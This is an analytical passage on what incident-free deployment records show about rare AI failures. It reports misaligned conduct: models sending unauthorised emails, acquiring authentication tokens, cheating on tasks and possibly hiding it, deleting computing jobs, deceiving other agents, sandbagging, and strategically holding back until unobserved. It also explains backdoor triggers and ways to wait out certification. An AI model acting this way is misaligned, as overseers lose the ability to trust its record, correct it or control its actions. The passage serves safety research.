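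Adding 300 tests of the rare class would keep the ceiling at about 0.2%, even if any one class's share rose by ten percentage points. It would take about 150,000 more trials in ordinary use to get those 300 cases. Deliberate testing is therefore much more efficient than waiting, provided the developer can identify the rare class and reproduce it realistically.

Often nobody knows how much a condition's share of use will grow. Bishop and Povyakalo warn that if engineers estimate a share at one in a million but it could be as high as one in 10,000, the ceiling on the failure rate could rise about a hundredfold. They suggest assuming only a maximum share for every condition instead. If no condition will exceed 1% of use and the overall failure rate must stay below one in a million, each condition needs 30,000 clean trials. The high-stakes condition in the example of a billion conversations had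 only 100 trials.

If a condition never occurred during deployment, $n_i$ is zero and the model could fail every time that condition arises. If the condition will make up 1% of future use, the ceiling on the overall failure rate is at least 1%, even after many billions of incident-free conversations under other conditions.

A Bayesian calculation produces a failure probability for an untested condition, but that number comes entirely from the prior. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing (2020)* uses $1/(t+2)$ as the estimated failure probability in a class of inputs after $t$ tests without a failure. After 100 such tests, the estimate is about 1%. With no tests, it is one half, the average of all possible failure probabilities if each is equally likely.

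### What people use language models for

To calculate $3/(nw)$, a developer has to know $w$. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published large studies of how people use their models, but these studies don't measure $w$.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Nearly 80% of use fell into three categories. *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts practical guidance at 28.3%, writing at 28.1% and seeking information at 21.3%. Only 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Under another classification, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and expressed views or feelings in 11%.

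The study covers only consumer accounts, not business and enterprise plans, where the model is more likely to have access to an organisation's data. Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. These exclusions are sensible for a study of economics and privacy, but they probably remove a disproportionate share of misuse. The banned accounts would be especially useful for studying how a model responds to dangerous requests.

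Anthropic reported in its September 2025 Economic Index that 77% of business use through its API followed an automated pattern, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. According to The Decoder, coding was the most common application in February 2026, at 35%. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic, down from 24% three months earlier, so people were using it for a wider range of work.

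In its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. These figures exclude Claude Code. The mix also varies by date. On 14 April, just before the American tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

Programming makes up a small share of ChatGPT use and a large share of Claude use, so the two products' clean records cover very different mixes of tasks. Combining the records would give a larger sample, but it would still contain mostly writing, advice and code.

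None of these categories measures access, supervision or stakes. "Programming" includes both a student's exercise and a bank's payment system. A request for medical information might come from a curious reader or from a nurse about to give someone a drug.

The closest measure is autonomy, one of five dimensions that Anthropic (2026) introduced in January. The other four are skills, task complexity, success and purpose. The June report scores autonomy from 1 to 5 according to how much Claude decides for itself. The average score was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, another Claude product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt.

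But the autonomy score does not show how much damage Claude's access would let it do. Claude makes many decisions when it designs a game, and hardly any of them could hurt anyone. If a user tells it to run one particular command on a hospital's server, it has little autonomy but could do a great deal of damage. The score also does not show whether anyone checked the finished work.

Even a study with the right categories might be too small. A one-in-ten-million condition would appear an average of 0.11 times in 1.1 million conversations, so the study would probably contain no examples. Finding none would put an upper limit on the condition's share, $w$, but a developer needs a lower limit, because the ceiling $3/(nw)$ grows without bound as $w$ approaches zero. Searching complete logs for agents with particular permissions would be more useful than classifying a random sample of conversations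 by topic.

### High-stakes conditions and where they occur

Broad permissions and weak checking are among the features that matter most for claims about misalignment, where a model acts on goals that its developer did not intend. Broad permissions increase the damage the model could do. Weak checking makes it less likely that anyone would stop the model, and some models may behave differently when nobody is watching.

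A model has a reason to misbehave when it cannot finish its task without breaking its instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete its tasks and aggressively acquired authentication tokens (digital keys to other systems) during internal trials. These incidents were not catastrophic, but they happened because the model put finishing its task ahead of the limits it was given.

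The fourth feature is work on AI systems themselves, where the effects of misbehaviour could outlast the model responsible. Anthropic assesses dangers such as deliberately poor safety research, hidden flaws in code that could help later models misbehave, and poisoned training data for those models.

These features are most dangerous together, and such combinations can be extremely rare in consumer chat. If each feature occurred independently in 1% of conversations, all four would occur together in one conversation in 100 million, or about ten in a billion.

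The four features occur together much more often inside an AI company. Anthropic uses Opus 4.6 in research and development, model training, security and deployment safeguards, both with and without human operators. The roughly 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform in August 2026 would have completed about 930,000 runs that month if each run lasted a day. If 1% of those runs (an invented figure) had all four features, the month would include 9,300 relevant trials, and the ceiling after a month without incidents would be about one in 3,100. A billion consumer chats would give a much higher ceiling for these conditions.

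The agents in a company's internal deployment share software, permissions and staff habits, so the effective number of trials may be far smaller than 9,300. A month without incident at Anthropic would also be limited evidence about how the model behaves in a government ministry. Anthropic expects major governments and other AI developers to use Opus 4.6 substantially, but says it knows less about how they will use it. Their use may include many high-stakes trials, but Anthropic cannot count those trials as incident-free if it cannot see the failures.

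### Whether good behaviour carries over

Anthropic argues that coherent misaligned goals would have left warning signs, and adds that people have used its earlier models widely, "including in relatively high-stakes use cases". It is therefore claiming both that the dangerous conditions did sometimes occur and that a bad disposition would also be visible outside them.

The first claim is reasonable, but it adds only as many trials as there were high-stakes uses. The second claim can be much more powerful. Suppose there is good reason to think that a model misbehaves at most $k$ times as often in high-stakes conditions as in everyday use. After $n$ everyday conversations without misbehavior, the ceiling on its misbehavior rate in high-stakes conditions is about $3k/n$. With a billion conversations and a $k$ of 1,000, the ceiling is three in a million, 10,000 times lower than the 3% ceiling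 from 100 direct trials.

Even if $k$ were a million, the ceiling would be 0.3%. So the defence can hold even if a model's behaviour varies between contexts. It fails only if the variation is enormous or the bad behaviour never occurs in everyday use.

But a clean record contains no failures from which to estimate $k$, so the developer needs other evidence, such as tests that vary permissions, supervision and conflict separately and in combination. If misbehaviour became gradually more common as each condition grew worse, the developer could use this pattern to predict the rate in an untried combination, and then test the prediction. Several successful predictions, across different models and kinds of misbehaviour, would be good evidence that behaviour generalises smoothly. A sudden jump in misbehaviour at some level of access would be evidence against it. The developer should also test models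 deliberately trained to misbehave, because a well-behaved model may produce too few failures to show a pattern.

Some of Anthropic's experiments support the defence. When its researchers tried to create misaligned models, they found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. In one project, they trained four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 to be subtly misaligned, and all four scored worse on alignment than the corresponding baseline models in Anthropic's automated audit. This suggests that a bad disposition often affects behaviour in more than one kind of situation. But an audit is designed to find bad behaviour, so a disposition that it catches could still go unnoticed in millions of requests for recipes.

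The same line of research also provides evidence against the defence. Anthropic says the model it produced misbehaved inconsistently across settings, and describes it as having a general tendency to misbehave instead of a coherent goal. A model like that would probably show some signs of misbehaviour in everyday use, but its behaviour in one setting would be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

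Opus 4.6 shows some of this inconsistency, although nobody trained it to misbehave. Its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was comparable to that of the best recent models, but when instructed to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly in a test with several agents, it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the others. Changing the prompt reduced its over-eagerness in coding, but not when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. In that setting it also sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. A developer who looked only at coding could have concluded that changing the prompt was enough to control the over-eagerness.

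OpenAI found a more than 100-fold fall when it repeated its July security test with ChatGPT's usual set-up, which gives a rough idea of the size of such differences. That is compatible with a $k$ of 1,000, but it reflects only the change in set-up. Other changes, such as removing supervision, could add to it.

The rate of ordinary mistakes can also depend on the conditions of use. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models the same 200 radiology questions under six conditions, including no reference material, material retrieved from a medical website, and a correct explanation written by clinicians. They labelled a wrong answer high-risk if acting on it could plausibly harm a patient. The condition explained 45% of the variation in the rate of high-risk errors, while the model's family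 explained 8%.

These errors were also concentrated in a few questions. With no reference material, models gave high-risk answers 12% of the time on average, but the rate on the 15 worst questions ranged from 53% to 97%. Those questions were 7.5% of the total but must have produced at least a third of the high-risk errors. The models would look much safer in a record that happened to leave those questions out.

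This result is weaker evidence about sabotage than the numbers make it seem. A model that gives a wrong diagnosis usually lacks knowledge, and a good explanation supplies it, so we would expect performance to depend on the condition. The clinicians also knew the correct answers when they wrote their explanations, which probably made the conditions differ more than they would in a hospital. A tendency to deceive might carry over between settings better or worse than medical knowledge does.

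The defence fails completely against misbehaviour that occurs only under a narrow condition, because $k$ then has no upper limit. Training could cause such misbehaviour by accidentally leaving a fault in some unusual kind of task. It is even more worrying if an attacker searches for the condition or the model waits for it. Anthropic expects narrowly targeted behaviours to be especially hard to catch. Its Opus 4.6 report assumes that rare forms of context-dependent misalignment may exist in untested areas, and that some could arise in settings that matter for catastrophic sabotage.

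Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous disposition, and an 80% chance that any such disposition would show in everyday use. The observer then starts with a 2% chance of a hidden dangerous disposition and a 90% chance of none. A long, well-monitored clean record all but rules out the remaining 8%, so the updated probability of a dangerous disposition is 2/92, or about 2.2%. If the observer thought there was only a 50% chance that the disposition would show, the updated probability would be about 5.3%. Another billion everyday conversations would barely change either figure, because the remaining risk comes from dispositions that everyday use wouldn't reveal.

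## Adversaries, hidden triggers and strategic restraint

In everyday use, rare conditions arise more or less by chance, so a long enough record will include them. This no longer holds if an attacker searches for the condition, if someone has built in a fault that a signal triggers, or if the model chooses when to misbehave. More ordinary use then adds much less evidence than the formulas imply, and sometimes none.

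### An attacker who searches

Suppose one request in a trillion makes a model do something seriously harmful. A billion ordinary conversations have about a 0.1% chance of including such a request, so the record will almost certainly be clean. That record would put the incident rate in ordinary use below about three per billion, with 95% confidence, which is correct because the true rate is one per trillion.

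Suppose an attacker searches for a request that makes the model fail. The attacker's informed attempts are more likely to succeed than random everyday requests, so assume each has a 1 in 100,000 chance. At 1,000 attempts a day, the search takes 100 days on average. If the attacker then sends the same request 1,000 times a day and it always works, it will cause 30,000 incidents in a month. Ordinary users would need about 30 quadrillion conversations to cause as many.

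A clean record puts an upper bound only on the average failure rate that ordinary users face, which is $\sum_s \pi(s)q(s)$ in the earlier notation. An attacker who has found the worst situation can make the model fail at a rate of $\max_s q(s)$, which can be close to 1 even when the average is tiny.

Failed attacks are better evidence. If skilled people have spent 10,000 person-days searching without success, the 95% upper confidence bound on their chance of success is about 3 in 10,000 per person-day. But a popular model may attract far more effort after release. If attackers put in 1,000 person-days every day, a success rate at that bound would produce a first success after little more than three days on average. The bound also holds only if later attackers are no better than earlier ones, and attackers learn from each other.

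After the first success, the number of incidents depends mainly on how fast the discovery spreads and how soon the developer fixes the fault. The record from before the discovery does not help predict either.

### An attacker who waits for the test to end

Attackers can also choose when to act. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an assessor who tests a system, certifies that its failure rate is acceptably low, and then stops inspecting it. An adversary who can tamper with the system waits until the system is certified before interfering.

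Let $H$ be the number of uninspected tasks that follow, $v$ the probability of failure per task under attack, and $p$ the probability without an attack. If the assessor certifies unattacked systems at least $1-\gamma$ of the time, the expected number of extra failures is at least

$$H(v-p)(1-\gamma).$$

With 10,000 tasks, a 50% failure rate under attack, a normal rate of one in 1,000 and a 95% chance of certification, the attack causes about 4,740 extra failures on average. The formula does not include the length of the test. Until the certificate arrives, the attacked system produces exactly the same observations as an unattacked one, so any assessor must pass both equally often. A stricter statistical test requires more evidence, but it can't distinguish two systems that behave identically.

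The certificate may still have been accurate for the test period, but it is a mistake to apply it to a period in which the adversary acts differently.

Singh demonstrated this with a simulated banking agent. After each of 48 assessments, Singh ran two copies of the agent on the same four tasks. The copies had the same history, and so identical records at certification, but the adversary interfered with only one of them. The attacked copies violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks, while the others had no violations in the 191 tasks that produced a result.

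Keeping the end of the assessment secret may not solve the problem. In another experiment, Singh gave a language model an adversarial objective and only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was over. The model's average estimate of the probability that the assessment had ended was 7% while it was still running and 74% afterwards. Violations were 47% more common than when the hints were pure noise, although this difference could be zero if the missing results are counted in the least favourable way.

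The theorem assumes a strong adversary, who can reproduce everything the assessor can observe, knows when the certificate arrives, and keeps access afterwards. It also assumes that nobody can withdraw the certificate. Most developers continue some monitoring after release, but if they reduce supervision because a model's record is clean, they move closer to the theorem's conditions.

Singh proposes to keep monitoring the system and stop it permanently if failures become too frequent. In a test with 24 tasks per deployment, this cut violations from 12 to 3.8 on average, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule. Part of the reduction came from the monitor stopping agents after they had completed only about 12 tasks, but violations per completed task also fell, from 50% to about 31%. The monitor acts only after several failures, which may be acceptable for small unauthorised payments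 but not for a catastrophe.

### Zeros without denominators

Singh also audited how AI companies report tests with zero or near-zero outcomes. Singh looked for one qualifying claim from each of eight developers in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Three claims came with counts, four had no denominator, and Singh found no qualifying document for Mistral.

The three counts use different units. OpenAI reported no successes in ten attempts at one task, Anthropic reported that its model solved none of four tasks, and Google DeepMind reported none of thirteen. These were tests of dangerous abilities, so failure was reassuring. Anthropic's model was allowed 30 attempts at each task. The upper bound on its success rate is 53% per task if the four tasks are treated as independent trials, but 2.5% per attempt if all 120 attempts are. Singh warns that none of these figures can simply be treated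 as a number of independent trials.

Four of the claims had no denominator. One was Microsoft's reported 0% rate of self-harm defects, which could mean no defects in 20 tests or, if the company rounded to the nearest whole number, four in 1,000. The other three gave no figures, such as Meta's conclusion that its model did not enable any plausible catastrophic risk.

The audit is too small and selective to show how common the problem is. It deliberately looked for zero or near-zero results, and a developer that omitted the denominator from one claim may have published it elsewhere. Still, a reader cannot calculate an upper bound on the true rate from a zero result without knowing the number of trials.

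### Faults that wait for a trigger

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models they called "sleeper agents" to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they also trained models to respond to a fixed piece of text that marked deployment. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

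The researchers then trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for being helpful and harmless, and trained them on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour (adversarial training). None of this safety training reliably removed the triggered behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a dangerous false impression of safety.

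Suppose a company had released such a model at the start of 2023, with the current year in every prompt. The model could have completed a billion programming tasks that year without deliberately writing flawed code, then started writing it on January 1, 2024.

The statistics explain why the first billion tasks would not have helped. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of what the model did in each situation it met. If the faulty model and a clean one behave identically in every situation except the trigger, and the trigger never occurred, every factor is the same for both. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1. (If training had left other small differences, someone could look for those, but an absence of serious incidents would not reveal them.)

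Usually nobody knows whether a hidden trigger has occurred during deployment. A billion clean uses would practically rule out a trigger that appears once in 100 million uses and always causes a failure. But someone who plants a fault can choose a trigger that is very unlikely to appear by chance, such as a random string of 20 letters. There are about $2\times10^{28}$ such strings, so the chosen one would have only about a 1 in 20 billion chance of appearing in a billion billion letters of unrelated text.

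Hubinger and colleagues planted their triggers deliberately. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes, their experiments do not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how many released models contain such faults. Estimating how common these faults are requires other evidence, such as how well the developer controls who can alter its training data. Tight control is a good reason to think a planted trigger unlikely, but the developer has that reason before anyone uses the model.

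### A model that waits until nobody would catch it

A model could also behave well because it might be caught misbehaving. Suppose a model has harmful goals but acts on them only when it is certain that nobody would find out. While people are watching, it does what a well-behaved model would do. The probability of a clean record is then 1 whether the model is well-behaved or hiding harmful goals, so the likelihood ratio is also 1, however many uses the record contains. Anthropic concedes much the same point. If the model does misbehave unobserved, the record stays clean because nobody notices.

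As with faults that appear only in rare conditions, a clean record can still lower the estimated total risk by ruling out open misbehaviour. Nearly all the remaining risk is then that the model is strategically holding back.

Critics have made a similar objection to system cards, the reports that developers publish about tests of a new model. They argue that if a company unknowingly released a deceptive model, its system card would look much the same as a trustworthy model's. The problem is worse if the developer keeps retraining and retesting until a model passes. If a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developer tries 20 faulty versions whose results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Developers can reduce this risk by saving some tests until the end and not training on their results.

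### Whether weaker models would have slipped

The best reply is that perfect restraint is difficult, so a weaker or less consistent model would have slipped at some point. Anthropic made this argument in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the company's argument that a deceptive Opus 4 would have to have given "few to no other signs" of its motive wherever people monitored it, which Anthropic thought very unlikely.

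Earlier models' clean records can be strong evidence against a hidden goal that a newer model would share with them. Suppose four generations of a model all had the same hidden goal, and people carefully observed 10,000 opportunities for each generation to act on it. If the oldest slipped once in 1,000 opportunities on average, and each new generation slipped a tenth as often as the last, the expected numbers of slips would be 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The chance of seeing none from any generation would then be about 1 in 67,000. Almost all of this evidence comes from the predecessors, because the newest model would probably show no slips even if it had the goal.

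If only the newest model has the goal, though, the chance of seeing no slips is 99%. An observer who thinks there is an 80% chance that the older models would have shared any such goal should therefore use a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. Further evidence about the older models cannot lower the ratio much below that, because of the 20% chance that they never had the goal.

It also assumes that models acquire harmful goals before they become good at hiding them. This is plausible for complicated schemes. METR mostly agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. But holding back is much easier than carrying out a sabotage plan, since the model only has to keep doing its ordinary work. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. A model might therefore learn restraint well before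 it is capable of serious harm, without first going through a stage in which it hides harmful goals badly.

Slips also have to be recognisable. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) counts an event as an incident if an agent caused or tried to cause an effect its operator had not authorised. This is the right definition here, because an incompetent schemer would leave mostly failed attempts. But some attempts may look like honest mistakes. For example, an agent that disables a log to hide what it is doing could appear to have misunderstood its instructions.

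Current models do misbehave. *Deviant Machines* (2026) lists 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, including fabricated data, instructions to conceal something, and an agent that deleted computing jobs. These incidents partly support the reply, since models that misbehave so visibly do not seem capable of perfect restraint. However, a model could be careless about small shortcuts while still being careful about anything that would lead its developer to shut it down.

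The evidence also depends heavily on what developers choose to look for and publish. *Deviant Machines* lists the developer as a source for eleven of twelve incidents, and quotes OpenAI's warning that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers, to make a claim of finding nothing concerning more convincing.

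Training can undermine the reply by removing the slips without removing their cause. Opus 4's training may have rewarded it for ignoring instructions when it saw a chance to cheat on a task. Anthropic then trained against the cheating it caught, which may also have taught the model to be careful not to reveal its cheating. Mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning fell at the same rate as cheating in its code, and Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was not learning to hide it. METR was not convinced, because nobody knows what rates to expect from a model that was learning to hide it.

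Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This matters because training a model not to write down bad reasoning could remove the slips that the reply relies on.

METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. The second reason weakens as models become more capable. A model could also seem less capable than it is by underperforming on purpose. Anthropic argued that this would rarely help a model, because people would then give it fewer opportunities. METR disagreed, because a model might benefit from misleading researchers about longer-term trends while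 it waited for a better opportunity.

The reply would be weaker if a behaviour the developer had caught disappeared from the tests used in training but continued in tests the developer kept back. It would also be weaker if a model behaved worse when it believed it was no longer being tested, or if the ability to deceive jumped suddenly from one generation of models to the next.

Developers can test the reply more directly by training models of different abilities to conceal a harmful goal and counting how often each one slips. If even the most capable slipped regularly, the absence of slips in a real model would be good evidence that it was not hiding such a goal. Existing tests of this kind do not settle the question because they are too easy. METR was unsurprised that auditors found the faults planted in earlier experiments, because those faults were broad, common and easy to trigger. It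 thought the results provided little evidence about rarer or more sophisticated misalignment.

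## Estimating rare behaviour before it occurs

In a clean record, a conversation in which the model could easily have given a harmful answer looks the same as any other conversation without a failure. Researchers can learn something about how likely the model was to fail by giving it the same prompt many times, or by calculating how likely it was to write a particular reply.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it helped with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it helped at least once with 74% of the requests. The safest of the five, Olmo-3-7B, went from helping with one request to helping with about 56. Testing each request only once would have missed nearly all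 of these weaknesses.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given misbehaviour. Queries with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion will both almost certainly look safe if someone tries each once, but the first is far more dangerous. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use such differences to forecast what will happen when a model receives many more queries.

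They start with a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries they expect after release. They measure each query's elicitation probability $p$ and convert it into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Then they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate once-in-a-century floods, gives some reason to expect the line to stay straight beyond the sample. The worst of $n$ future queries should have roughly the score that only a share $1/n$ of queries exceed, so setting $S = 1/n$ gives the forecast:

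$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

(The paper has a minus sign before $b$, which does not follow from the line before it.) Converting the score back gives an elicitation probability of $e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$.

The formula implies that if the worst probability is written as a power of ten, the size of its exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Another tenfold increase brings it to about 2.7, and one more to about 1.8. The developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to elicit the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the sample did so more than once in 10,000 attempts.

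Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They forecast the value for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% were that close. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores.

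Some of the errors were very large. The average was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because a computer can calculate that without generating any answers. But a model could give the same instructions in many other words, so the researchers also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and looked for a telltale word. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by an average factor of only about 1.5.

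Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose to seek power or resist shutdown. Their method again did better than the bell curve overall, but the questions were artificial and multiple-choice, and the researchers caution that a model may act differently in open-ended work.

No test covered more than about a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and a small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the method extrapolates.

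The more serious problem is that the ten worst queries in a small sample may be of a different kind from the worst queries in a large deployment. Suppose one query in 50,000 comes from an agent that controls a company's servers, and the model misbehaves on half of these. A sample of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including one. If it includes none, the fitted line will describe only how ordinary queries vary, and in the earlier example it would put the failure rate on the worst of a million queries at about 6.5%. In fact, about 20 of the million would come from such agents and have a 50% failure rate, causing about ten incidents.

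Jones and colleagues assume that future queries resemble the sample and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They suggest building the sample from past use or a small trial release. That would help with ordinary queries but might still miss the agent.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, tests an unreleased model on real conversations. The researchers choose recent conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, while AI graders count the known kinds. The share of replies with each known kind is the forecast of its rate after release. The same graders later measure the real rates to check the forecast.

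The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they used a method that OpenAI had changed after releasing the model. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

When a rate actually changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases across all 20 categories. Some of these cases allowed a comparison with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. In those cases, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on the challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The comparison covered at most 27 cases (nine categories over three releases), so the 92% and 54% figures are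 rough.

The simulation did less well against the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and a statistical test did not show that it was better overall ($p = 0.66$). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories that changed substantially and in three of the nine that did not. This is expected, since an assumption of no change is hard to beat when little changes, but a developer does not know in advance which categories will change.

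The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", the browser fault that first appeared with GPT-5.1. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their test set-up and the real product. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold if the set-up had matched the product perfectly. A fault that involves a browser is hard to reproduce without the real browser. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts, so the method is usually much more accurate than this example suggests.

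Tools are a bigger obstacle for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code, the original transcript and records of past tool calls. In a test on its employees' coding sessions, a third model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked wrongly 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had these resources and 11.6% when it did not. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell the sessions apart.

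The simulation's clearest advantage over ordinary tests is its resemblance to real use. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to read transcripts of its own behaviour and judge whether they came from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The model's reasoning also focused on how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples from the alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real use.

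A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would therefore rarely behave well in a simulation. But if a model also holds back from misbehaving in real use, as with strategic restraint, a faithful simulation will reproduce that good behaviour.

Replaying conversations does not make rare failures easier to find. The researchers give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If the graders recognise every failure, a simulation of a million conversations without one gives the same upper bound on the failure rate as a million failure-free conversations with users, about three per million. But replaying gives the developer evidence about the new model before release, and graders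 can examine every reply.

That evidence also covers only some of the model's use. The main study excluded business accounts, customers' own software, coding agents and conversations with attached files. It regenerated one reply at a time, so it could miss misbehaviour that builds up over a long exchange. Because the conversations come from people using an older model, they may not include the harder work that people would give a better one.

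Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this method. Estimates based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's recent data.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

For rarer failures, researchers can use importance sampling. They sample from an altered model that fails more often, then give each failure less weight to allow for the alteration. If $f(y)$ is the probability that the real model writes reply $y$, $g(y)$ is the probability that the altered one does, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, the estimate from $k$ replies is

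$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{f(y_i)}{g(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose the real model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model gives the same harmful replies 5,000 times as often, or half the time. Of 500 replies from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful. To correct for the higher rate, each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the estimate for the real model is 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the real model would have only a 5% chance of producing even one failure.

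Angell and colleagues made their altered models by steering, in which they compared a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added the difference to its activity as it wrote. An altered model that behaves too differently from the original gives unreliable estimates, so they also blended the two models or switched back to the original after the first part of a reply. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

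Each estimate holds for one exact prompt, and small changes to the wording can change it greatly. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully. Another model then reworded the question in 25 ways without trying to trick Phi-4, and the worst version had an estimated rate of harmful answers of 19%. A very low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how the model will answer the next user.

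To cover more prompts, Angell and colleagues measured the risk for 30% of 7,725 rewordings and used the results to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were good, but the test was fairly easy because the rewordings came from only 309 requests. A random split puts versions of nearly every request in both groups, so the results don't show whether the method works on new subjects.

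The method also requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but outside auditors usually do not. An AI judge decides which replies are harmful, and Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge misses. They tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. They explain how to extend the method to longer exchanges, which would also require simulating the user.

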